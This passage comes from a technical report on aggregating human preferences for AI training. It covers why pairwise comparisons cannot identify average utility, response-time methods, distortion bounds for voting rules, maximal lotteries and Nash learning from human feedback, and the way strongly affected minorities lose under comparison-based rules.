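Their measure also differs from average utility. In their main simulation, they drew each voter's value for each option independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, so every step in a ranking represents the same expected difference in value. A utilitarian who saw only these voters' rankings would therefore do best to choose the Borda winner.

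## What pairwise data can and cannot identify

Nitzan and Nitzan knew how their simulated voters' values were distributed, but someone with real comparisons doesn't, and has to ask whether the comparisons alone could show which option has the higher average utility. Statisticians call this a question of identification. Data identify a quantity, such as the average gain from choosing A over B, if any two populations that differ in that quantity would produce different data. If two such populations could produce the same data, collecting more of it will not help tell them apart.

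### Two towns with the same win rate

Suppose we collect one comparison of A and B from each of a very large number of residents in two towns, and everyone answers according to the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1. In the mild town, everybody prefers A by 0.39. In the divided town, 60% of residents prefer A by 5 and 40% prefer B by 15. A wins 59.6% of the comparisons in both towns:

$$\sigma(0.39) \approx 0.6\,\sigma(5) + 0.4\,\sigma(-15) \approx 0.596$$

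Average utility favours A by 0.39 in the mild town and B by 3 in the divided one (0.4 × 15 minus 0.6 × 5). Someone who saw only the win rate couldn't tell which town it came from. Adjusting the later decimals of 0.39 slightly makes the two win rates exactly equal, so answers from more residents wouldn't help distinguish the towns.

How strongly the minority in the divided town prefers B has almost no effect on the comparison data. A resident who prefers B by 10 chooses A about once in 22,000 comparisons, and one who prefers B by 15 about once in 3.3 million. If the minority preferred B by 1,000, A would still win 59.6% of comparisons, even though B's average utility would be 397 higher. If they preferred B by only 7, A's average utility would be 0.2 higher, and its win rate would still round to 59.6%.

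Halpern and colleagues give the general argument. Let d be how much a person prefers A to B, with a negative number if she prefers B, and let F be the link function that turns d into her probability of choosing A. With n people, the pooled win rate is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i F(d_i)$$

A utilitarian wants the average of d, but pairwise data give the average of F(d). When F is curved, equal changes in d have unequal effects on the win rate. With the logistic curve, a preference that falls from 1 to 0 lowers a person's chance of choosing A by 23 percentage points, while one that rises from 4 to 5 raises it by only about 1 point. If one resident's preference for A falls from 1 to 0 and twenty others' preferences rise from 4 to 5, the win rate hardly changes, though the total gain from A rises by 19. If people never make mistakes, F is a step function and the win rate is the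 share of people who prefer A, regardless of how strongly they prefer it.

Halpern and colleagues conclude that unless F is linear, win rates can't reliably identify the option with the higher average utility, even with one prompt and two responses. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) likewise finds that a developer cannot learn the average reward from anonymous preferences.

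Adding more options to the comparisons doesn't remove the problem. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, construct a population in which every pair of options splits 50/50 although one option is much better on average. With β = 10, for instance, suppose 4.8% of people value option A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 95.2% value A at 0 and everything else at 0.01. The small group chooses A almost every time. The large group is so close to indifferent that it chooses A in 47.5% of comparisons, so A wins half of its comparisons overall. A's average utility is about five times that of any other option, but every option has the same win rate, so a rule that uses only win rates can do no better than pick at random.

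### When vote totals do measure total utility

The argument fails if F is a straight line, meaning that each extra unit of preference adds the same amount, c, to the chance of choosing A. The win rate is then one half plus c times the average preference, so anyone who knows c can calculate the average preference from the win rate.

Gölz and colleagues describe a case of this kind that Ioannis Caragiannis and Ariel Procaccia studied in 2011. Each person's utilities for the options add up to 1, and she votes for one option at random, with a probability equal to its utility. The number of votes for an option is then an unbiased estimate of its total utility.

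We can fit the original 60/40 case to these assumptions. Suppose each of the sixty values the pool at 0.6 and the library at 0.4, and each of the forty values the pool at 0.2 and the library at 0.8. The forty still care three times as much, since their gap is 0.6 and the sixty's is 0.2.

| | Expected votes for the pool | Expected votes for the library |
|---|---|---|
| From the sixty | 36 | 24 |
| From the forty | 8 | 32 |
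| Total | 44 | 56 |

The totals are also the total utilities of the two options, and the library wins. In a town of a hundred people, the pool would still get a majority by chance about 8% of the time, but in a large electorate it hardly ever would.

Real voters have no reason to behave like this. Someone who values the pool at 0.6 does best by voting for it every time, and if everybody does that, the pool wins by 60 to 40 again. Requiring utilities to add up to 1 also gives each person the same total to divide among the options, which is another convention for comparing people. The case is useful mainly because it shows that the problem lies in how the probability of choosing an option depends on strength of preference. Random choices can carry enough information about strength to find the best option if that relationship has the right shape, which the logistic curve has only approximately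 and only near its middle.

### A second comparison from each person

Pooled data don't record which answers came from the same person. Suppose we ask every resident of the two towns to compare A and B twice, and each resident's second answer doesn't depend on her first. In the mild town, where each resident's choice is close to a coin toss, the two answers match 52% of the time. In the divided town, they match 99% of the time. Asking each person twice therefore lets us tell the two towns apart, which we couldn't do by asking each person once, however many people we asked.

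Asking residents the same question twice still doesn't show which option is better in the divided town. A has the higher average utility if the minority prefers B by 7, but B does if they prefer it by 10. The rate at which residents repeat their answers differs by less than a tenth of a percentage point between these cases. People may also remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make the mild town look divided.

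Asking about different pairs avoids the memory problem. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) studies this approach and first proves that one comparison per person is enough to find the option with the highest average utility. This result seems to contradict the claims above.

Suppose chatbot answers differ only in length and accuracy, and a person's utility is a weighted sum of the two. For 60% of people, the weights are 0.2 on length and 0.98 on accuracy. The other 40% dislike long answers, and their weights are −0.6 and 0.8. If one answer is a unit longer than another and equally accurate, 60% prefer the longer answer by 0.2 and 40% prefer the shorter one by 0.6. The win rate for that pair shows only the 60/40 split.

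But the developer can also ask about pairs in which the two answers differ in accuracy. The 60% will accept a loss of up to about 0.2 units of accuracy to get the longer answer. The 40% will refuse the longer answer unless it is at least 0.75 units more accurate. As the longer answer's relative accuracy rises, the share of people who choose it therefore jumps from zero to 60% at the first threshold and to 100% at the second. The developer can find both jumps by asking many strangers one question each. The jumps show how much accuracy each group would give up to get the length it prefers.

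These are exchange rates within each person's own preferences, so adding up gains across people also requires a common unit. Ge and colleagues supply one by assuming that the squares of each person's weights add up to 1, as they nearly do in both groups here. The average weight on length is then −0.12, so the shorter answer is better. Suppose instead that the 40% care a third as much about everything, with weights of −0.2 and 0.27. They would answer every possible question as before, but the average weight on length would be 0.04 and the longer answer would be better. The theorem finds the best option only because it assumes that nobody cares more than anybody else overall. Sceptics and utilitarians disagree about that assumption, and the comparisons provide no evidence about it.

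The theorem also applies only if a developer can produce pairs of answers that differ in any chosen combination of qualities. This may be feasible for length and accuracy, but it is much harder for the many features that distinguish real answers.

Under the same assumptions, one comparison per person can't show how unequally people benefit. Suppose half of one population loves long answers, half hates them, and nobody cares about formality. In another population, half love formality, half hate it, and nobody cares about length. Both populations split 50/50 on every pair of answers. Two comparisons per person make them easy to tell apart if the longer answer is slightly more formal in one comparison and slightly less formal in the other. People who care about length choose the longer answer both times or neither time, while people who care about formality choose it exactly once.

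Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences in their model, not just its average and spread. A single question about whether a preference exceeds some threshold of strength is also enough, for almost any threshold. They extend the results for two or more comparisons to people who answer with Bradley–Terry noise. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports a related conclusion by Chidambaram and colleagues that, when groups have systematically different preferences, training on anonymous binary choices can mix the groups' signals, and only additional structure or richer feedback can separate them.

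Forcing people to choose may also hide answers that favour neither option. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) asks whether disagreement in binary data comes from these hidden answers, from lasting differences between people, or from both. A developer who lets annotators report a tie would learn more about the mild town, where most people barely care, than about the divided one, where the open question is how strong the strong preferences are.

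### Choosing the best of three

A developer could show each person three responses and ask for the best, instead of asking for a second comparison. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) analyses such choices, assuming that people's utilities follow a joint normal distribution. In that model, someone who likes one response more than most people do may also tend to like certain others.

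Pairwise data can't reveal these tendencies. Suppose A and B are nearly identical formal answers, C is a chatty one, and tastes for the two styles are evenly divided. All three pairs then split 50/50, as they would if tastes for the three answers were unrelated. But when people choose the best of three, the chatty answer gets about half the choices if A and B are near-copies and a third if tastes are unrelated. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that for any three or more options, infinitely many different distributions fit the same pairwise win rates, but only one fits the best-of-three choices. Best-of-three choices add information about whole rankings. For example, the share of people who rank A above B above C is the share who prefer B to C minus the share who choose B as the best of the three.

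Under the normal model, a 60% win rate for A means that the average preference for A is about a quarter of the standard deviation, which measures how widely preferences vary. The average could be 0.25 with a standard deviation of 1, or 2.5 with a standard deviation of 10. A developer can use best-of-three choices to compare the standard deviations for different pairs, and so tell whether the average difference between A and B is larger than the one between B and C. The overall unit remains arbitrary, and Cherapanamjeri and colleagues fix it by convention.

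However, their assumption of normality rules out the main problem in this report's 60/40 case before anyone collects data. A normal distribution is symmetrical, so the side with more people always has the larger total gain. The model therefore cannot represent a population like the divided town, where a minority has much stronger preferences than the majority. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues find that best-of-three data improve predictions of what a particular user will like on several real datasets, but the data are weak evidence about whether a minority cares more. Without the normality assumption, multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten would not change her choice from three options, or from thirty.

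### Why strong preferences may produce faster answers

Response times contain information that no set of choices does. Psychologists often explain them with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until she has enough to decide. The running total of this evidence starts at zero and moves at random, but drifts towards the option she prefers. The speed of the drift, v, is her strength of preference. She chooses A if the total reaches an upper boundary, b, and B if it reaches −b.

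Someone with a strong preference drifts quickly, so she reaches a boundary sooner and rarely reaches the wrong one. If we ignore the times, her chance of choosing A is σ(2bv), which is the Bradley–Terry model with β equal to 2b. A cautious person has a high boundary and makes few mistakes, but takes longer. Her average response time is

$$E[T] = \frac{b}{v}\tanh(bv)$$

The total is b when she chooses A and −b when she chooses B, so it averages b tanh(bv) when she chooses. Since it grows by v per unit of time on average, the average time is b tanh(bv)/v. When a preference is strong, tanh(bv) is close to 1 and the time is close to b/v, so doubling the strength halves the time. Choice frequencies, however, barely change as a strong preference gets stronger. At β = 1, a preference of 15 produces nearly the same choices as a preference of 5 but takes a third of the time.

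If we scale the model so that residents of the mild town take 10 seconds on average, the two towns look like this:

| | Mild town | Divided town |
|---|---|---|
| Share choosing A | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| Higher average utility | A, by 0.39 | B, by 3 |
| Average time of those choosing A | 10 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Average time of those choosing B | 10 seconds | 1.4 seconds |

The response times show that people in the divided town care more, and that those who choose B care most. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) use response times to estimate average utility. They weight each answer by a function of its time, count it as positive for A and negative for B, and take the average. They prove that this estimate is right on average for any distribution of preferences if the boundary is known. They can also estimate the boundary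 from the same data, mostly from the fastest answers. The method needs only one anonymous choice per person, so a developer would not have to track annotators or ask them anything twice.

The main assumption is that everybody has the same boundary. Echenique and colleagues present response times as a way around Arrow's theorem because response times make strength of preference measurable, but they need the shared boundary to compare one person's strength with another's. If hasty people have half the boundary of careful people, they take about half as long to answer when their preferences are strong, and so appear to care twice as much. List described how a fixed link between utility and an observable sign would make interpersonal comparisons possible, and response time is a sign of this kind. A sceptic can reasonably ask why the same response time should mean the same gain for everyone.

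*Time will tell* (2018) makes weaker assumptions. It uses response times to recover which option a person prefers when her choices are noisy, without presuming a particular process behind her answers. Its conclusions are mainly about the order of preferences, so they don't supply the quantities that a utilitarian would add up.

### How well response times work in practice

The best evidence in these papers comes from an experiment by Amasino and colleagues (2019) on choices between sums of money at different dates. In *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) fitted a drift-diffusion model to 100 choices by each participant and used it to predict 40 others. The predictions were wrong 6% of the time on average, and about 95% of the response times fell within one standard deviation of the predicted mean. A model fitted to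 choices alone predicted less accurately. Participants also appeared more patient when response times were included.

This is good evidence that response times contain information about one person's preferences. It doesn't test whether equally fast answers from different participants indicate equally strong preferences, because each model was fitted to a single person. The later paper tested the anonymous method on simulated data and on data from the same experiment. The method did as well as a version that was given the boundary, while estimates from choices alone remained biased however much data they used. But both versions relied on the drift-diffusion model, so comparing them can't show whether the model's measure of strength matches how much people stand to gain.

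Reading time is a serious problem for chatbot comparisons. An annotator may need a minute to read two long answers before weighing them. In the example above, response times for a mild preference and a very strong one differ by less than 9 seconds. Someone who reads 20% faster than average saves 10 seconds on a one-minute read, so her mild preferences would look stronger than a slower reader's intense ones. Echenique and colleagues discuss an adjustment for the time people need to take in the options, but it has to account for differences between readers as well as between texts.

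Difficulty also affects speed. Because a typo is quicker to spot than a dangerous dose, the model would give the typo more importance. On hard tasks, people's mistakes are sometimes faster than their correct answers, which the basic model can't explain. Psychologists have extended it by letting the running total start at a random point. In another extension, the drift changes with the option a person is looking at, so her speed depends partly on where she looks.

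Careless answers may do the most damage. Echenique and colleagues' formula gives a very fast answer a weight of roughly b/t − 1/b, where t is the response time, so halving the time more than doubles the weight. The formula would therefore treat an annotator who clicks at random to finish sooner as having extremely strong preferences. Her clicks would also distort the estimate of the boundary, which depends on the fastest answers. If annotators learned that speed increased their influence, they would have a reason to hurry.

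Standard datasets for training language models don't yet include response times, though they would take almost no effort to record. A developer could correct for differences in reading speed and care by collecting many answers from each annotator and learning her usual pace. But that would require recording who gave each answer, which the anonymous method was designed to avoid.

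## How much average utility is lost when strength is ignored

When comparisons can't show which option has the higher average utility, any rule that relies on them will sometimes pick the wrong one. In the 60/40 vote, majority rule gives the town an average utility of 0.6, half of the 1.2 it could have had, and other towns could lose more.

### Distortion as a worst case

The computer scientists Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein proposed a measure of this loss in 2006 and called it distortion. For a single population, we divide the average utility of the best option by the average utility that the rule delivers. A rule's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take, or the limit it approaches:

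$$\text{dist}(f) = \sup_{\text{populations}} \frac{\max_x U(x)}{U(f)}$$

Here U(x) is the average utility of option x, and U(f) is the average utility of the option that rule f chooses. A distortion of 1 means that the rule always chooses an option with the highest average utility. A distortion of 4 means that, in the worst population, the chosen option has a quarter of the average utility of the best one.

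The average loss under majority rule depends on how often a majority with mild preferences faces a minority with strong ones, which ballots don't show. Theorists therefore use worst-case guarantees, which hold for every population that fits the assumptions. The drawback is that one unusual population can determine the whole result.

Distortion is informative only if utilities are limited in some way. If each of the forty could gain a million times as much as each of the sixty, the ratio would be about 667,000, and a larger multiple would raise it further. The ratio also depends on where zero is set. Suppose everyone in the 60/40 vote gets one extra unit whichever option wins. The averages become 1.6 and 2.2, and the ratio falls from 2 to about 1.4, although the difference between the options is still 0.6. Sen showed that a shared unit is enough for adding up gains, but distortion also needs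 a shared zero. Theorists assume one, so a distortion of 3 may describe very different losses in different models.

### Rankings with normalised utilities

In the classical model, each person's utilities are at least zero and add up to 1, and voters rank the options honestly. In the worst case for a 60/40 vote between two options, each of the sixty slightly prefers the pool but values it and the library at almost exactly 0.5 each, while each of the forty values the library at 1 and the pool at 0. The pool wins with a total utility of about 30, whereas the library would have produced about 70, a ratio of about 2.33. If the vote is almost evenly split, the worst-case ratio is about 3.

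The loss can be much larger with more options. Suppose 90 people form nine groups of ten, and each group has its own favourite among nine options. Everyone ranks a tenth option, a compromise, second. A rule that sees only these rankings faces two dangers:

| Option chosen | Utilities that would make the choice bad | Total from the chosen option | Total from the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| The compromise | Everyone values her favourite at 1 and the rest at 0 | 0 | 10 |
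| One group's favourite | That group values all ten options at 0.1; everyone else values her favourite and the compromise at 0.5 each | 1 | 41 |

The Borda rule picks the compromise here because second place earns 8 points on every ballot. Its loss is therefore unbounded, as is that of any rule that always elects an option that beats every other in pairwise votes. Plurality rule picks a group's favourite and may lose a factor of 41.

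Under plurality rule with m options, the best option's average utility is at most m² times the winner's. The winner gets at least 1/m of the first places, and each of those voters values her first choice at 1/m or more, so the winner's average utility is at least 1/m², while no option can average more than 1. Abbaszadeh and colleagues report that no deterministic rule, meaning one that always picks the same winner from the same ballots, can guarantee a factor of lower order than m². Rules that pick the winner partly at random do better, but their worst-case loss still grows at least in proportion to the square root of m.

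Gölz and colleagues think these results count against the classical model. The model favors plurality rule, which most voting theorists disregard, and rates the Borda rule poorly because of a loss that occurs only if people care about nothing except their first choice. Its estimates of lost utility are high because it assumes that rankings contain no information about strength of preference.

### Utilities as distances

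Another approach places voters and options in a space and assumes that voters prefer closer options. A good rule then chooses an option whose total distance from the voters is small, and distortion is that total divided by the smallest total for any option.

Suppose the sites for the pool and the library are 2 km apart. The sixty live at the midpoint, just on the pool's side, and the forty live next to the library site. If the pool wins, people travel 140 km in total (60 × 1 plus 40 × 2). They would have travelled only 60 km to the library, so the ratio is again 2.33, and it approaches 3 as the vote approaches an even split.

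No arrangement of homes can make a 60/40 vote worse than this. Each of the 60 pool voters lives at least 1 km from the library, so the total distance to the library is at least 60 km. Going to the pool adds no distance for pool voters and at most 2 km for each of the 40 library voters, or 80 km in total. The total distance to the pool is therefore at most 140/60 times the total distance to the library.

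Unlike the classical ratio, this one need not grow with the number of options. Elliot Anshelevich and colleagues proved that no deterministic rule can guarantee a factor below 3, and that the Copeland rule, which counts how many pairwise contests each option wins, guarantees a factor of 5. Later work lowered the best known guarantee to 4.236 and then, in 2020, to 3. The first rule to reach 3 chooses a winner that passes a matching test, which at least one option always does. An option passes if the ballots can be redistributed, one to each voter, so that every voter ranks that option at least as high as the first choice on the ballot she receives, which may be her own.

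These guarantees are good because distances restrict how strong a preference can be. Nobody in the example can prefer the library by more than 2 km. Gölz and colleagues object that distances also restrict tastes. If one person likes both x and y, then anyone else who likes x must be fairly close to y as well. This is reasonable for the sites of public buildings, but two people who love the same novel may disagree completely about music.

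### When people's mistakes carry information

Gölz and colleagues drop the fixed total and the distances. Each user can value each option anywhere from 0 to 1, and she compares pairs according to the Bradley–Terry model, with her own utilities and a β that is the same for everyone. Since two values can differ by at most 1, β determines how reliably people express the strongest possible preference. At β = 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the wrong one 0.7% of the time.

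Even with unlimited data, if each user supplies one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many options. The proof uses populations like the one described earlier, in which every pair splits 50/50 although one option is much better on average. At β = 5, suppose 19.9% of users value option a at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 80.1% value a at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The small group chooses a in 99.3% of its comparisons, and the large group, which barely cares, chooses a in 37.8%:

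$$0.199 \times 0.993 + 0.801 \times 0.378 \approx 0.5$$

Option a has an average utility of 0.199 and every other option has 0.080, so a is about 2.5 times as good. The data would look the same if we relabelled the options so that another one was best, so a rule can do no better than guess. With two options, a guess has a 50% chance of picking a, and the ratio of a's average utility to the expected average utility of the guess is only 1.43. With ten options the ratio is 2.16, and with a hundred it is 2.45. As the large group's preference becomes weaker still, and the small group shrinks to keep the win rates even, the ratio approaches the formula's value of 2.53.

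Gölz and colleagues show that many familiar rules can't do better than the formula even when each user makes several comparisons. The extra comparisons could help because someone who prefers a to one option will usually prefer it to the others too. If the large group's value for the other options rises from 0.1 to 0.11, a loses every pairwise contest by about 51 to 49, though its average utility is still more than twice that of any other option. Voting theorists call such an option a Condorcet loser, and most think a decent rule should avoid electing one, which in this population means rejecting the option with the highest average utility.

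Many repeated answers from the same person would remove the problem. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how many repetitions a developer needs to rank AI models by average utility.

### Why maximal lotteries reach the limit

A maximal lottery can be defined by a game in which two players each name an option, and each player's payoff is the margin by which people prefer her option to her opponent's. The lottery is a way of choosing an option at random that doesn't lose on average, whatever the opponent does.

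When majority preferences form a cycle, the lottery chooses randomly among several options. Suppose A beats B by 10 percentage points, B beats C by 20 and C beats A by 30. The lottery then picks A with probability 1/3, B with probability 1/2 and C with probability 1/6. Its expected margin against A, for example, is zero, because it picks B half the time and loses by 10 points, and picks C a sixth of the time and wins by 30.

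The proof that maximal lotteries reach the limit replaces the logistic curve with straight lines. Let d be the difference u(x) − u(y) for one user. Her chance of choosing x rises fastest when d is near zero, where the curve's slope is β/4. A straight line from the middle of the curve to its value at d = 1 has a smaller slope, βℓ, where

$$\ell = \frac{\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12}{\beta}$$

At β = 5, ℓ is about 0.099, compared with 0.25 for the steepest part. When d is positive, her chance of choosing x exceeds one half by at most βd/4. When d is negative, it falls short of one half by at least βℓ times the size of d. Because utilities are never negative, one inequality covers both cases:

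$$\sigma(\beta d)-\tfrac12 \;\le\; \beta\left(\tfrac14 u(x)-\ell\,u(y)\right)$$

The right-hand side is linear in the utilities, so we can average over all users and replace each u with the average utility U. Now let x be drawn from the maximal lottery and let y be the best option. The lottery wins at least half of these comparisons, so the left-hand side can't be negative on average. It follows that

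$$\frac{U(\text{best})}{U(\text{lottery})} \;\le\; \frac{1}{4\ell} = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

This equals the limit that no rule can beat. The loss comes entirely from the bend in the choice-probability curve. If choice probabilities rose in a straight line, ℓ would be 1/4 and nothing would be lost.

The Borda rule does worse because its winner need not do well against the best option. It only has to do well against an average opponent. The proof for Borda therefore uses the inequality twice, once to compare the winner with the average option and once to bring in the best one, and the guarantee is the square of the earlier figure. Gölz and colleagues don't know whether Borda's true worst case is that bad, but they prove that it is always worse than the maximal lottery's. Their formulas give these values:

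| β | Chance of a mistake on the strongest possible preference | Worst-case factor for maximal lotteries | Worst-case factor for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.12 to 1.17 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.45 to 1.72 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 2.53 | 3.48 to 6.42 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 8.03 to 25.0 |

Unlike in the classical model, the factors don't depend on the number of options, which is a large improvement. They get worse as people become more reliable, because there are fewer mistakes to reveal whose preferences are mild, as in the 60/40 table. Very noisy answers bring the factor close to 1, but only with unlimited data. The error from a limited sample grows as β shrinks, so a developer would need many more comparisons.

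Gölz and colleagues suggest that a realistic β is about 4.6, the value at which people would choose a worthless answer over a perfect one 1% of the time. The best guarantee is then a factor of about 2.34, which they call quite reasonable, but it still allows a developer to end up with 43% of the attainable average utility. The figure also depends heavily on why people make these mistakes. If most are slips of the finger, which happen however much a person cares, they are weak evidence of strength and the guarantee doesn't apply. If the true rate for a maximal preference is one in a thousand, the factor rises to 3.46.

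With only two options, majority rule, Borda and maximal lotteries all choose whichever option wins more comparisons, so changing the rule doesn't help. In the 60/40 town at β = 2, all three pick A and lose half the attainable utility. Maximal lotteries have an advantage only when there are three or more options.

### What this means for training AI models

In 2024, Rémi Munos and colleagues turned the idea of a maximal lottery into a training method called Nash learning from human feedback. Developers fit a model that predicts which of two responses people would prefer, without giving each response a single score. They then train the language model against versions of itself and reward it when its responses win. At the end point of this process, no rival model would win more than half of its comparisons against the trained model on average. According to *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), the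 original motive was that a single score can't represent circular preferences.

A chatbot can follow a lottery more easily than a town can, because it answers the same question many times and can vary its answers, whereas a town that chooses a building by lottery gets only one outcome. Lotteries also help when a model generates many versions of one answer. Halpern and colleagues note that adding exact copies of a response doesn't affect a maximal lottery, though near-copies can still change it.

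When nothing restricts how far training can move the model, RLHF follows the Borda rule and so has the same larger worst-case loss. Nash learning keeps its guarantee even with the usual penalty for moving too far from the original model, when its result is compared with the best model that is no further from the original. With that penalty, RLHF's loss can grow exponentially with β, because the fitted scores may favour an answer that only a tiny minority wants. If developers also choose the two responses in each pair in a correlated way, the loss has no upper limit for a given β.

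The exponential result is less alarming for current practice than it sounds, because it requires most comparisons to involve responses that the original model almost never gives. Lambert instead recommends comparing responses from a recent version of the model. When the compared responses come from the original model, Gölz and colleagues know of no case worse than Borda's, but they leave open how large the loss can be.

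Public rankings of AI models have a similar problem. Visitors to Chatbot Arena enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models, and say which is better. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to these votes, so its top-ranked model is a Borda winner. By the same bounds, at β = 5 another model on the list could be at least 3.48 times as useful to the average visitor. Chatbot Arena also shows new and highly ranked models more often than others, and Gölz and colleagues warn that the ranking can be very sensitive to which pairs of models are compared.

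None of these guarantees applies to particular groups of users. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that Nash learning optimises its lottery for the whole population, so a group within it may get much less than the guaranteed share. Training a separate lottery for each combination of overlapping groups would avoid this, but ten groups could need up to 1,024 lotteries.

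### Marking strong preferences on a ballot

Voters could supply a little of the missing information about strength, which might reduce the loss. In 2023, Anson Kahng, Mohamad Latifian and Nisarg Shah proposed a format in which each voter ranks the options and marks the gap between each option and the next as ordinary or strong. Bob, the vegetarian, would mark the gap directly after pizza as strong, and Alice would not.

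Abbaszadeh and colleagues study these ballots when voters prefer nearer options. They call a step strong if the nearer option is at most α times as far away as the next one. With α = 1/3, a voter marks a step as strong when the next option is at least three times as far from her as the nearer one. The mark compares two of her own distances, so it gives information about how much she cares compared with other people only if we assume that everyone shares a common space.

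The benefit of marks depends on whether voters must use them. If voters must mark every strong step and no others, an unmarked step means that the two options are fairly close in value. When marking is voluntary, an unmarked step gives no information about the gap, because the voter may not have bothered to mark it. Voters might mark nothing at all, which would leave ordinary rankings, so the best worst-case factor for voluntary marks is still 3.

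Mandatory marks can reduce the worst-case loss. For two options on a line, Abbaszadeh and colleagues give a lower bound that falls to about 1.83 at the most favourable α (roughly 0.41). They propose a rule that they conjecture reaches this bound. With ten options, no rule can guarantee less than about 2.4 for any α, and with many more options the limit rises back towards 3.

The results are better if voters divide the options into a few good ones and a long list of bad ones, which Abbaszadeh and colleagues think is common. Their rule gives points to each voter's top choices, and the number of choices that earn points depends on where her first strong mark falls. If α = 1/3 and every voter's first strong mark comes right after her first or second choice, the rule guarantees a factor of 2.33. If 10% of voters place their first strong mark later, the guarantee weakens to 2.70. If more than a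 sixth do, it is no better than the 3 available from plain rankings.

Kahng and his co-authors also introduced the price of ignoring intensities, which measures how much is lost when officials ignore the marks. For a given set of ballots, it is the worst-case loss of a choice made without the marks divided by the worst-case loss of the best choice made with them. The price of the whole format is the highest such ratio that no rule can avoid without access to the marks.

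Suppose one voter ranks four options a, b, c, d and another ranks them c, d, a, b. Without marks for strong preferences, the pair a, b looks the same as the pair c, d. If officials pick c or d, the marks might have shown that the first voter strongly prefers a to b and b to c, while the second voter has no strong preferences between adjacent options. With α = 1/2, choosing a would then lose at most a factor of 1.35 in average utility, whereas the officials' choice could lose a factor of 3. Ignoring the marks therefore makes the worst-case factor about 2.2 times as large (3 divided by 1.35). If officials instead pick a or b, marks on the second voter's ballot could make that choice equally bad.

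Ignoring voluntary marks can lose almost as much average utility as ignoring required ones. With ten options and α = 1/2, the price is at least 2.8 in both versions. A voluntary format offers no better guarantee in advance, because voters may leave the marks out, but officials who discard the marks they receive may give up most of the possible improvement. AI developers are in a similar position when they collect ratings of how much better one response is than another and then reduce them to a plain choice.

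All of this assumes that voters mark their ballots honestly. Under the same assumption, more detailed questions can reduce the loss further. Abbaszadeh and colleagues report that, in the classical model, asking each voter for the numerical value of one option reduces the best factor from order m² to order m. A number of questions of order (log m)² is enough to keep the factor constant.

### How typical the worst case is

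A factor of 2.5 describes a population that someone designed to be as bad as possible. The population used to prove the limit at β = 5 needs a precise balance between a small group that cares a great deal and a large one that hardly cares. If we keep everyone's utilities the same and vary only the size of the small group, the loss changes quickly:

| Share who value a at 1 | Win rate of a | Average utility of a | Average utility of the others | Factor lost |
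|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 41% | 0.05 | 0.095 | 1 |
| 10% | 44% | 0.10 | 0.090 | 1.11 |
| 15% | 47% | 0.15 | 0.085 | 1.76 |
| 19% | 49% | 0.19 | 0.081 | 2.35 |
| 25% | 53% | 0.25 | 0.075 | 1 |

Rules that follow the win rates choose wrongly only when the small group's share is between about 9% and 20%. Below that range, option a is not the best option, and above it, option a wins. If every share from 0 to 40% were equally likely, following the comparisons would lose about 8% of the attainable average utility, compared with 60% in the worst case. The 8% figure depends on an arbitrary assumption about which shares are likely, which a worst-case measure does not need.

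For majority votes between two options, a more general calculation is possible. Suppose a very large electorate votes, and each person is equally likely to prefer either option, independently of everyone else and of how strongly she feels. Let s be the strength of a person's preference. A planner who knew everyone's strength would do better than a coin toss by some average amount, and majority rule captures this fraction of it:

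$$\frac{E[s]}{\sqrt{E[s^2]}}$$

The total gain and the vote margin behave like two correlated normal variables here, and their correlation is the fraction of the possible gain that majority rule captures. If everyone cares equally, majority rule captures all of it. If strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it captures 87%. If one person in ten cares ten times as much as the rest, it captures 58%, and if one in a hundred cares a hundred times as much, only 20%. Losses are modest when people care to similar degrees, but when a decision matters far more to a few people than to the rest, they can be severe on average, even without any contrived balance.

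The calculation leaves out any tendency for people who care strongly, such as residents beside a planned road, to be on the same side. Such a tendency could raise or lower the loss, depending on whether those people are usually in the minority.

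## Whether strongly affected minorities are the ones who lose

A fall in average utility can mean that everyone lost a little or that a few people lost a great deal. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* raises the second possibility, that training on comparisons smooths away rare but important preferences. This is a real danger because of how choices register strength, though the same mechanism can also give a tiny minority too much weight.

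### Why extra strength stops counting

Nobody can choose an option more than 100% of the time. A person who is indifferent picks A in half of her comparisons, so even the strongest preference for A can add only another 50 percentage points. The table shows how much of a preference registers at β = 1, compared with a straight line that starts at the same slope:

| Strength of preference for A | Points added to the chance of choosing A | Points a straight line would add | Share that registers |
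|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.2 | 12.5 | 98% |
| 1 | 23.1 | 25 | 92% |
| 3 | 45.3 | 75 | 60% |
| 10 | 50.0 | 250 | 20% |
| 30 | 50.0 | 750 | 7% |

A mild preference counts almost in full, while most of a very strong one disappears. This sets a minimum size for any minority that hopes to win. If each member of the majority has a preference of strength s, and t stands for 2σ(βs) − 1, the minority loses, however much it cares, unless its share of the population is greater than

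$$\frac{t}{1+t}$$

The minimum is about 5% when βs is 0.1, 32% when it is 1, and almost 50% when it is 5. There is no minimum under average utility, because a 5% minority gains more in total than the majority loses whenever its members care more than 19 times as much as the majority's members do.

If everyone within each group cares equally and β is the same for all, every mistake of this kind harms the minority. When the majority cares at least as much as the minority, its option should win, and it does. When the minority cares more, the curve shrinks the advantage its stronger preference gives it, so the only possible mistake is that its option loses when it should win.

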